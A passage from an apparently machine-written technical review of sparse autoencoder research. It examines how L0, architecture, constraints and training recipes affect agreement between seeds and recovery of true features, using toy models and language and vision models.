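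At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, the researchers started training from the true dictionary, so a bad random start could not explain a wrong result. Training still moved the autoencoder away from that dictionary. When the correlations were positive, the latents for the four features other than f₀ each gained a positive component of f₀ and no component of one another. When the correlations were negative, they gained a negative component of f₀.

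The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions with random correlations. Feature probabilities range from 0.345 down to 0.05, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11. (If the probabilities fell linearly, they would add up to 9.9, so the actual rates must be slightly higher.) An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct.

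They then compared two dictionaries at an L0 of 5 on 100,000 fresh samples:

| Dictionary | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Learned, with blended latents | 2.73 |
| True features | 4.88 |

Papers on sparse autoencoders commonly rank dictionaries by reconstruction error at equal sparsity. A researcher who ranked these dictionaries that way would reject the true one. Another restart would not help, because it would minimise the same error.

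*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post on an earlier toy model, suggests that restarts reveal some wrong settings better than others. The model has 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. With L0 set to 4, the autoencoder blended f₀ into all the other latents. At 6 and 8 it also learned wrong latents, but without a systematic pattern, which the post attributes to the data having several perfect reconstructions. If that explanation is right, different seeds should often reach different solutions when L0 is too high, and restarts would reveal the problem. When L0 is too low, correlations between features push every run toward the same kind of blend.

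The post also describes training on the same data with a different objective, the reconstruction error at an L0 of 4 plus 20 times the error at an L0 of 8. Neither L0 is correct, but the combination recovered all the true features. Blending features no longer reduced the total loss, because the term with eight active latents penalised it.

### Why training leaves the true dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a theorem that covers the case where training starts from the true solution. The model is a tied TopK autoencoder without biases, with one latent for each true feature, and the true features are perpendicular. The true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error if, on some inputs, a feature j is present but its latent misses the top k while another latent i is active. This happens whenever some inputs contain more than k features.

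The proof tilts latent i slightly toward feature j:

l_i = (f_i + ε f_j)/√(1 + ε²)

Let m_i and m_j be the amounts of the two features in an input. The tilt has a different effect on different inputs:

1. If j is present but its latent is inactive, the error in the plane of the two features is (m_j − εm_i)²/(1 + ε²). For small ε this falls by about 2εm_i m_j.
2. If j is absent, or present with its own latent active, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε².
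3. If latent i is inactive, nothing changes.

For small enough ε, the reduction in error on the first kind of input outweighs the increase on inputs without j, however rare the first kind is. With m_i = 1, m_j = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the error on an input of the first kind falls from 0.64 to 0.49, while the error on an input without j rises by only 0.01.

The theorem does not fully explain the experiments. It predicts blending whenever two features occur together, correlated or not, but an appendix experiment found none between uncorrelated features. The tilt in the proof is also always positive, because m_i and m_j are positive, and this contradicts a remark after the proof that negative correlation reverses the sign. The mismatch probably arises because the theorem leaves out the bias. With a bias, an autoencoder's latents need to reconstruct only departures from the average, which depend on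 the correlation, as in the single-latent calculation.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that training moves away from the correct dictionary "regardless of initialization", but they prove only that it cannot settle there. Whether restarts agree depends on where training ends up instead, which is a separate question.

### A training schedule that traps runs

A wrong shared setting can harm the result even if the researcher later corrects it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the 50-feature model to train autoencoders whose L0 changed steadily over the first 25,000 steps and then stayed at the correct value of 11 for the last 5,000. The autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 learned the true features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

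Both runs finished with the same objective, and under that objective the true dictionary is almost perfect. The researchers think the blends learned at low L0 are a local minimum that is hard to train out of. That seems plausible, but 5,000 steps at the right setting are not many, and longer training might have repaired more of the latents.

Restarts with the same schedule would all pass through the same period of low L0, so any agreement at the end could come from that period. But this error is easier to catch than a wrong final L0. The true dictionary has the lower loss here, so a run with a different schedule can reconstruct better than the trapped ones, which would reveal the error.

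### A warning sign in the decoder

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of blending that does not require the true features. Their score, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder columns in one dictionary:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j

If two latents both contain some of the same third feature, their directions overlap and the score goes up. For example, suppose that in the five-feature model the latent for f₀ is correct, and each of the other four is its own feature plus 0.3 of f₀, rescaled to length 1. If two runs learn exactly this dictionary, the scores are:

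| | Agreement (PW-MCC) | Recovery (GT-MCC) | c_dec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two runs with the same blends | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

The researchers trained five seeds at each L0 they tested on the 50-feature model, and c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each. They also checked these with sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a labelled property of a text from only a few latents. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama, c_dec rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at about the same L0. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public autoencoders they looked up had an L0 below 100.

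The agreement with sparse probing matters because sparse probing uses labels and c_dec does not. But a low c_dec does not prove that a dictionary is correct. Rotating two perpendicular true features by 45 degrees gives a dictionary with a c_dec of zero and no correct latents. The score also relies on the true features being nearly perpendicular. If a language model represents related concepts with overlapping directions, the correct dictionary would have a higher c_dec than one with artificially separated directions.

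Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are fairly cautious about the score, recommending it alongside other tests for ruling out values of L0 that are clearly too low. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve is almost flat above an L0 of 200, and its lowest point lies somewhere in the flat part. Even ruling out low values required comparing autoencoders with different L0 settings, because any number of seeds at a single L0, such as 50, would have given only one point on the curve.

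### Whether the seeds learn the same blends

The experiments with several seeds show that the amount of blending is reproducible, but not that the individual latents are. Because c_dec is a single number for a whole dictionary, two dictionaries with entirely different latents can have the same score. The appendices also test narrow autoencoders and true features that overlap, but for repeated seeds they report only c_dec. Neither the main text nor the appendices match the latents of one seed with those of another.

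In simple cases, we have good reason to expect similar blends from different seeds. The single-latent model has only one minimum, and the blends in the five-feature model followed the correlation matrix, which is the same for every seed. But the five-feature run with an L0 of 1.8 started from the true dictionary, so it cannot show how much random starts would have mattered. In the 50-feature model at an L0 of 5, many different sets of blends might reach an error close to 2.73. Computing PW-MCC between that model's five existing dictionaries would show whether their blends are similar.

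*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that wrong settings always produce the same mixed features. It reports 200 training runs on data with 256 known features, with 20 seeds for each setting. No run recovered all the features, and no run contained an active latent that met the study's preregistered definition of a merged pair. At the best of five sparsity penalties, an average of only 23 features had a latent with a cosine of 0.90 or more. Most latents were evidently neither correct nor clean mixtures of two features. Seeds can differ more in diffuse errors like these than in the small models' blends, but the reported cosines compare latents only with the true features, so they don't show how much the runs differed from each other.

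Width also mattered in that study. At one setting, doubling the latents from 256 to 512 raised the median best cosine from 0.57 to 0.71. So 256 latents were not enough for 256 features in practice, although having as many latents as features was enough in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smaller experiments.

### Is there one correct L0?

The post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* makes the boldest version of the argument, claiming that the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the underlying distribution. This makes sense in a toy model, where the researchers decide how many features occur. It is much less clear that a true L0 exists for a language model.

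The best L0 depends on the autoencoder's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the 50-feature model only 25 latents, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. The latents were cleaner at that L0 than at others but still imperfect, because the autoencoder was too narrow. A language model's autoencoder is probably always too narrow as well, so its best L0 would depend as much on the autoencoder as on the model.

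A single average L0 can also be too low for some latents and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this happened at an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where most latents seemed less blended than at 200 but another group responded strongly to many inputs. JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0, as one would expect if this suspicion is right.

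*Priors in Time* (2025) describes a related problem. Standard autoencoders treat sparsity as if it had the same distribution at every position in a text, but the number of concepts represented in language model activations grows as the text goes on. A fixed number of active latents could then be too high near the beginning and too low near the end. BatchTopK partly avoids this problem by letting the number vary between inputs, but even if the average is correct, the number could be wrong at individual positions.

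A reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* accepted that there is a correct L0 only if the goal is to extract the "true features" from the activations. The reader asked what the goal should be if there are almost infinitely many features, each rarer or less important than the last. The reply was that width and L0 are separate matters, and that even then "hopefully only a small / finite number" of features would be active on any one input. But if many features are active very weakly, that number depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active, and there may not be a natural threshold in the data.

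Different uses may also call for different values of L0. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0 controls a trade-off between precision (how often a latent is right when it is active) and recall (how many of a feature's occurrences it catches). Someone searching for every instance of deception would accept more false alarms than someone who wants to edit one concept without changing others.

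Some L0 settings were still plainly too low. Whether or not Gemma-2-2B has a true L0, sparse probing got worse when L0 was well below 200, and in the toy models the wrong dictionaries had better loss than the correct ones. A researcher who trains ten seeds at an L0 of 50 and finds that they agree still needs to train at 100, 200 and 400 before deciding what the agreement means.

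## Agreement produced by architecture, training recipe or added constraints

Like width and L0, the encoder architecture, the training recipe and any extra terms in the objective stay the same across restarts and limit which dictionaries a run can find. Some researchers tighten these limits on purpose to make runs agree more often. Higher agreement does not by itself show that a method finds more of the true features, since an algorithm that always returns the same output agrees with itself perfectly even if that output is wrong.

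### What a one-step encoder can compute

Classical sparse coding searches for the best sparse activations for an input, adjusting them over many steps until the reconstruction stops improving. A sparse autoencoder computes activations with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity. This is much faster, but the activations can be worse than the best ones for the same dictionary. Researchers call the difference the amortisation gap, because computation done once in training replaces a separate search for each later input.

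Suppose three features in a plane occur one at a time, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A ReLU latent for the middle feature must be active on that feature and inactive on the other two. It cannot do this without a bias, because the middle direction is a positive mixture of the outer ones. With the encoder row (2.41, 2.41) and a bias of −2.41, it works as long as every feature has strength 1:

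| Input | Correct activation | Encoder's activation |
|---|---|---|
| First feature, strength 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle feature, strength 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First feature, strength 2 | 0 | 2.41 |
| Middle feature, strength 2 | 2 | 4.41 |

A search would get all four right. So would a TopK encoder with k = 1 and the feature directions as its rows, because only the best-matching latent stays active. But the ReLU encoder cannot handle both strengths with any seed, so training may produce a different dictionary that works better with that encoder.

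*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that an autoencoder solves the dictionary learning problem under a constraint imposed by its encoder, and that its solution may differ from the one full sparse coding would find.

### The geometry that each architecture assumes

Hindupur and colleagues work out the assumptions built into each encoder by determining which inputs can activate a latent. A latent can represent one concept cleanly only if those inputs form a region that fits the concept's shape in activation space.

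| Autoencoder | Region where a latent is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | a set of pyramids pointing out from the origin | concepts differ in angle and all have the same dimension |
| SpaDE | the neighbourhood of a learned point | concepts are separated by distance |

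SpaDE, their own design, computes the squared distance from the input to each learned point, then gives the nearest points positive activations that add up to 1.

The test of these assumptions used points in a plane, where each concept was a Gaussian cluster. A straight line could separate each outer cluster from the rest, but not the inner clusters, which were closer to the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one at any sparsity level. A latent would score exactly 0.5 if it were active on the whole inner cluster and on two others of the same size, and the similarity plots do show three concepts sharing latents. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

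Restarting a ReLU autoencoder cannot fix this. The required line does not exist, whether or not the runs agree.

A second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with each cluster's own dimension ranging from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. With k = 8, it did so only for the 6-dimensional cluster. The other autoencoders did much better because they can use more latents for some inputs than for others.

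SpaDE did well on data built to meet its assumption. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim it is the best autoencoder in general. They note that concepts not separated by distance could still share latents, and they tested only concepts that never occur together.

An even earlier choice is whether latents stand for directions or for points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares the two for concepts that form a curved shape. A group of directions can span the space containing the shape, while points act as landmarks spread over the shape itself. Describing a circle might take only the axes of a plane if latents are directions, but a ring of landmarks if they are points. Restarts of one method cannot show which description suits the network better.

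### Building directions from the data

Archetypal autoencoders are the clearest attempt to increase stability with a constraint. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. An ordinary autoencoder can place its directions anywhere, including far from any real activation.

Using all the data points would be too expensive, so they first run k-means and keep the centres. In their main experiments there are 32,000. The dictionary, with one direction per row, is

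D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the fixed centres, and each row of W contains the weights for one direction. Λ is a small correction, and the parameter δ limits its size. Training changes only W, Λ and the encoder. The strict version sets δ to 0, and the version with a correction is called RA-SAE ("relaxed archetypal").

The researchers measured agreement over four runs with essentially the same score as PW-MCC, using activations from DINOv2, a vision model. To measure correctness, they made twelve sets of collages, each image showing four different objects from a known collection. They then checked how accurately the best single latent could tell whether an object was present. The DINOv2 results for four methods were:

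| Method | Variance explained | Agreement | Accuracy on known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.542 | 0.814 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.925 | 0.830 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.933 | 0.765 |
| RA-SAE | 89% | 0.927 | 0.945 |

(The two NMF methods are matrix factorisations that restrict the signs of some entries. Convex NMF also builds its parts from data points.)

RA-SAE greatly increased agreement over TopK with almost no loss of reconstruction, and its accuracy also rose, which is evidence for the method. But three methods have nearly the same agreement, and their accuracy ranges from 0.765 to 0.945. Convex NMF has the highest agreement in the table and the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy may be close to chance, because always answering "absent" would score 56% for the smallest collection, which had 9 objects, and 80% for the largest, which had 20. The comparison between agreement and accuracy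 is indirect, because the agreement scores come from ordinary photographs and the accuracy scores from collages. The collage test also gave every method exactly as many latents as objects, which nobody can do for a real network.

Part of RA-SAE's agreement may come from its initialization. In the published pseudocode, W begins as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so the initial dictionary is the first centres on the list. If all runs use the same centres, they start with the same decoder, and the seed affects only other parts of training. The score of 0.927 would then reflect both the constraint and the shared initialization. Giving each run a different random selection of centres would separate the two effects.

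The null baseline is also higher for RA-SAE. The published stable ranks, which measure how evenly a dictionary spreads over its space, imply that a single axis accounts for 17% of the total squared length of RA-SAE's directions, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Unrelated directions are therefore more alike in an RA-SAE dictionary than in a TopK one. This effect is probably too small to explain a score of 0.927, but comparing dictionaries made from random averages of the centres would show how much it contributes.

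In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the strict constraint can make restarts agree on the wrong answer. Suppose every activation is one colour plus one shape, each always with strength 1, and the autoencoder has four latents and k = 2. An ordinary TopK autoencoder can reconstruct the data exactly with either the four true features or the four combinations, so restarts may reach different solutions. The strict constraint allows only directions that are weighted averages of data points. Every such average contains as much shape as colour, which rules out all four true features. For example, the allowed direction closest to pure blue is the average of a blue square and a blue circle, with a cosine of 0.82. The four combinations are then the only exact solution, so every successful restart learns them.

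In this example, subtracting the mean from the data beforehand removes the problem. The average of a blue square and a blue circle then points exactly along the difference between blue and red. Fel and colleagues standardised their data, so the example shows a risk of the constraint but does not explain their results.

### Penalising large weights

A gentler way to narrow the options is to penalise large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds this term to the objective:

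λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

In the language model experiments, every decoder column has length 1, so the decoder part is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder.

The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using three seeds. They counted a latent as alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions was above 0.1. The share of alive latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%.

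Most of this increase comes from a smaller denominator, because the penalty eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 alive in the autoencoder with k = 40. The number of strictly shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect that the penalty mainly helps by finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones. They left that comparison to future work.

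There were no known true features to recover, so they tested whether the latents were useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its text. Another language model judged whether the text had moved toward or away from the latent's supposed concept. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary autoencoder and 13.0% for the regularised one. However, they steered only with latents that had a valid automatic explanation. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary autoencoder had a valid explanation, compared with 185 of 300 from the regularised autoencoder. If the other 115 count as failures, the regularised autoencoder's success rate falls to 8%.

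Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average overlap between decoder columns as a warning sign of blended features. At k = 40, counting only live latents, this overlap was 0.043 without the penalty and 0.042 with it. Agreement therefore rose steeply while the overlap barely changed. At k = 320, however, the overlap fell from 0.035 to 0.028.

The same researchers used images of handwritten digits to measure how the training recipe affects agreement. Following a common default, they started each decoder as a copy of its encoder and kept the decoder columns at length 1. Without any weight penalty, these two changes raised the share of latents with a match above 0.7 from 4% to 48%, but raised the share passing the strict criterion only from 0% to 1.7%. The experiment changed both settings at once, so it does not show which mattered more.

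A recipe can also lead all runs into the same error, as an L0 schedule that starts too low might do.

### Fixing some latents in advance

Feature anchoring adds outside knowledge directly. Tang and colleagues choose some known directions and penalize the squared distance between these directions and the first few encoder rows and decoder columns. The anchored latents should then be nearly the same in every run, whether or not the chosen directions are true features.

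They did not measure agreement, but the direct effect of anchoring on agreement in a large dictionary must be small. In the ablation experiments on their synthetic benchmark, they anchored 100 of 16,000 latents. Even if agreement on those 100 rose from zero to perfect, PW-MCC would rise by less than 0.01. For a larger increase, anchoring would have to change the other latents as well.

It did seem to help the other latents find true features. In the benchmark's main test, which scored only features that were not anchors, recovery rose for all three of the better methods:

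| Autoencoder | Without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |

The anchors here were true features, the most favourable case. The gain was also inconsistent. With k = 64, recovery for TopK fell from 93.9% to 93.4%.

Tang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, as their real network. Their anchors were the average embeddings of 30 image classes, and they scored the result against class averages too. The average best match for TopK rose from 0.517 to 0.851. However, the formula for the anchors does not subtract the overall mean, so different class averages probably share a large common component. A latent anchored to one class could then score well on many others without the autoencoder having learned anything about them. Because the anchors and the scoring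 targets are both class averages, the test also cannot show whether class averages are the right description of CLIP's features.

### Training for agreement

Some methods reward agreement directly. Mutual Feature Regularization, which *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* discusses as earlier work, trains several autoencoders in parallel and encourages them to learn similar latents. The idea is that latents found by several runs are more likely to be genuine. But the runs are no longer independent, so their agreement partly measures how well the training made them agree. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool latents from many seeds after training and keep the most reproducible ones.

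They also list methods that intervene less directly. One orders the latents and trains them in nested groups, much as a Matryoshka autoencoder does. Another assigns latents to groups with different target activation frequencies. A third trains the autoencoder on text generated by the language model itself, because outside text may be unlike anything the model would produce. Its developers report better agreement between seeds. Agreement could have risen because the generated text is better training data, or because it is narrower and contains fewer features to find, and the agreement figure alone is not enough to tell which.

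### When a constraint is justified

Researchers can still use constraints. The uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries relies on one, a limit of k active features per input, and it identifies the true dictionary only if that limit holds. Fel and colleagues make a similar point, citing results on disentangled representations that show an autoencoder is not guaranteed to find the underlying concepts unless its built-in assumptions match the process that generated the data.

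Ordinary autoencoders also make assumptions, as the ReLU latents on the inner clusters showed, so it would be unfair to criticise archetypal autoencoders for restricting the dictionary while treating TopK as neutral. If a constraint is true and excludes only wrong dictionaries, the higher agreement is welcome. The objection applies when the constraint is false, or when nobody has checked it and the agreement it produces is the only evidence offered.

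One way to check a constraint is to loosen it and compare the results with something the constraint did not determine. Fel and colleagues did this with image classifiers. The final layer of a classifier has one weight vector per class, so these are directions that the network demonstrably uses. For each class, they found the most similar dictionary direction, then averaged the similarities. On ConvNeXt, one of their vision models, the results were:

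| Dictionary size | TopK | Strict archetypal (δ = 0) | Relaxed (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.168 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| about 2,000 | 0.167 | 0.360 | 0.212 |
| about 32,000 | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |

The strict constraint beat TopK at every size, which supports keeping directions close to the data. The test may somewhat favour the strict constraint, because averages of similar images tend to point toward class directions. With 32,000 latents, however, the relaxed version did much better than the strict one, so the strict constraint was excluding directions closer to those the classifier uses. With 512 latents, the relaxed version did worse than even TopK. The right amount of constraint therefore depended on the dictionary size. Fel and colleagues could see this only because they compared the directions with the classifier's own weights.

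## Agreement and control experiments on real language models

Fel and colleagues could compare their dictionaries with the final weights of an image classifier. There is no such reference for the middle layers of a language model, because nobody knows which features they contain. Researchers who train autoencoders on language models therefore measure how well different seeds agree, then look for indirect signs that the shared latents matter, such as whether removing those latents damages the model.

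### How well seeds agree

The best-known figure comes from Paulo and Belrose. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, and found that two seeds shared only 30% of their latents. Later studies report higher numbers, but they use different models, widths and measures:

| Study | Model | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
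| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | strict match, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | strict match, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | PW-MCC | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | average share of other runs with a match | 0.75 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | match in both other seeds | 64% |

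The 42% and the 0.80 on Pythia-160M are closer than they look. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the PW-MCC average but nothing to a count of matches. PW-MCC also ignores the encoder. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each architecture and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC over three seeds, so their 0.80 is close to the best they could achieve and higher than a typical autoencoder would score.

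More seeds and longer training reduce the disagreement but do not eliminate it. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

Matched latents tend to respond to similar text. Song and colleagues generated explanations for both latents in each pair and asked a language model to rate their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. But two latents that both fail on the same words would also receive matching explanations, so a high rating does not show that the explanations are right.

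### Is TopK more stable than L1?

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. But Song and colleagues trained seven architectures and found that TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC, above the standard L1 autoencoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues made the most closely controlled comparison, using one layer of GPT-2 and 16,384 latents in every run. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it has a match in at most 5%.

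| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

L1 autoencoders were more stable than TopK autoencoders but reconstructed less well. Worse reconstruction does not fully explain their greater stability, because the second L1 autoencoder and the first TopK one explained almost the same variance but differed by 14 percentage points in their share of stable latents.

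Width cannot explain the conflict with Song and colleagues, who also used 16,384 latents. Width may help explain some older GPT-2 results, in which L1 autoencoders with fewer latents had over 90% of their latents in common.

Rarely active latents are a more likely cause. The standard autoencoder of Song and colleagues had many latents in the lowest frequency range, and these contributed almost nothing to its score. A latent that never activates receives no training signal from the reconstruction and can stay near its random starting direction. If a quarter of the latents were inactive and had an average cosine of 0.1, and the rest matched at 0.95, PW-MCC would be 0.74. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives inactive latents, which may have prevented this drop in the score.

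Training length and the choice of model may matter too. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, and some of their architectures were still improving at the end. BatchTopK started behind the Gated architecture and later overtook it. Both comparisons that favour L1 used GPT-2, and the one that favours TopK used Pythia-160M. Training both kinds of autoencoder on both models, with the same treatment of inactive latents, would separate these explanations.

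Even a settled ranking of architectures by stability would not show which one finds more true features. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, TopK recovered most of the true features and the L1 autoencoder recovered none. So even if L1 is more stable on GPT-2, that is no reason to prefer its dictionary.

### Settings that raise both agreement and error

Among TopK autoencoders, agreement rises as k falls. Paulo and Belrose observed this on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share rose from 50% to 62% as k fell from 80 to 32. In the Pythia-70M autoencoders of Lim and colleagues, the stable share was 64% for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and 3% for k = 256, although at k = 256 only a fifth of the latents were active often enough to evaluate.

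Seeds agree more when k, the number of latents that can be active, is low. This is worrying because absorption and blending also tend to get worse at low k. Paulo and Belrose argued that absorption is not the main cause of disagreement between seeds, because other researchers had found more absorption at lower k and after longer training, and both of these changes made seeds agree more. The same findings imply that lowering k and training longer, two common ways of raising agreement, may also increase absorption.

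The evidence for this is indirect. The absorption trends come from other autoencoders, and Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own, though the usual test was not designed for the type of layer they studied. Still, it is a good reason not to follow Song and colleagues' suggestion to choose k by agreement alone. They expect agreement to fall when k is too small, which would make the best value easy to find. Neither the GPT-2 nor the Pythia-70M experiments show this fall in the range of k they cover.

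Lim and colleagues also found that statistics from a single run help predict which of its latents will recur under other seeds, a pattern that could again have either a good or a bad explanation. They trained a simple classifier on six statistics for each latent, including how often it is active. Its AUROC was 0.87, which is the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Guessing would give 0.5.

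The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It reached 0.82, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that receive latents in every run.

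They also checked whether crowded latents matched only by chance. They randomly rotated the other seed's dictionary, which preserves its crowding but breaks any real correspondence, and the AUROC of crowding fell to 0.50. Matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

But crowding can also be a symptom of error, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that blending makes latents overlap more. If every run learned the same blends, the blended latents would be crowded and stable. They would also pass both checks, since they would correspond across seeds and be active on the same tokens. Training at several values of k and checking whether the most crowded latents change direction would help distinguish the two explanations.

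### Removing stable and unstable latents

The best evidence that stable latents matter comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with k = 64, all on the same billion tokens in the same order. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

Stable and unstable latents respond to different kinds of text. Automatic explanations of unstable latents often describe spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Explanations of stable latents more often describe phrases and grammar, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% of explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 sorted 88 of 100 latents into the right group using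 only the explanations.

The researchers then switched off random sets of stable or unstable latents and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. This made the unstable sets active about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing them still reduced the variance explained only slightly, while removing the stable sets reduced it much more. The results were similar when the researchers fed the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

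This is a point in favour of stability. A researcher with limited time should study the latents that recur, since the others have little effect individually and often describe fragments of words.

But a latent's influence does not establish that it is correct. Training favors latents that reduce reconstruction error, so we should expect different runs to learn the most useful ones, whether or not they match true features. In the toy model of absorption, removing the correct child latent from an input with both features leaves a squared error of 1, because the parent latent still reconstructs its part. Removing the absorbed child latent leaves an error of 2, because the parent latent is inactive. The masking experiment would therefore make the absorbed latent look more important than the correct one.

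A stable latent can also have a flaw that its explanation doesn't mention. Gerasimov and colleagues scored each explanation by whether a language model could use it to predict which of 14 passages activated the latent, but they chose only two of those passages at random. The explanation "words starting with S" could receive a perfect score even if the latent never activates on "short", because the test would detect this only if "short" appeared in a random passage.

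### What unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents share some structure across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the stable and unstable groups, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which a group's directions spread. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. The main directions of one seed's unstable group also accounted for much of the unstable group in other seeds.

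They suggest that the runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it differently, as happened with the plane in their synthetic data. In that test, they recovered some of the true directions by clustering what remained after subtracting the stable latents' contributions. So a latent that fails to recur may still be part of a real structure in the activations.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the synthetic example, since the region has 450 dimensions rather than the two of a plane. Activations also vary more in some directions than in others, and this pattern is the same for every seed. Random directions drawn to match this pattern would occupy a similar region in each run without representing any feature. Comparing the unstable latents with such random directions would show how much of the overlap needs another explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their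 results do not prove that every unstable latent arises from a shared subspace.

They also pooled the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the 16,384 latents that had the highest reappearance rates. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. An autoencoder initialized with the least reproducible latents did worse than one initialized with random directions and trained for just as long.

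On standard benchmarks, the results for the pooled dictionary were mixed:

| Test | Ordinary | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a labelled concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing an unwanted correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Choosing latents for stability slightly improved detection and explanation but slightly worsened selective editing. Pooling latents across seeds can remove quirks of individual seeds, but it keeps any error that most seeds share. Further training made some pooled latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction.

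### Whether matched latents do the same thing

The test that Li ran on matched latents in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, compares the change in the encoder's output from removing a latent, δ, with the change from removing its match, δ′. The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

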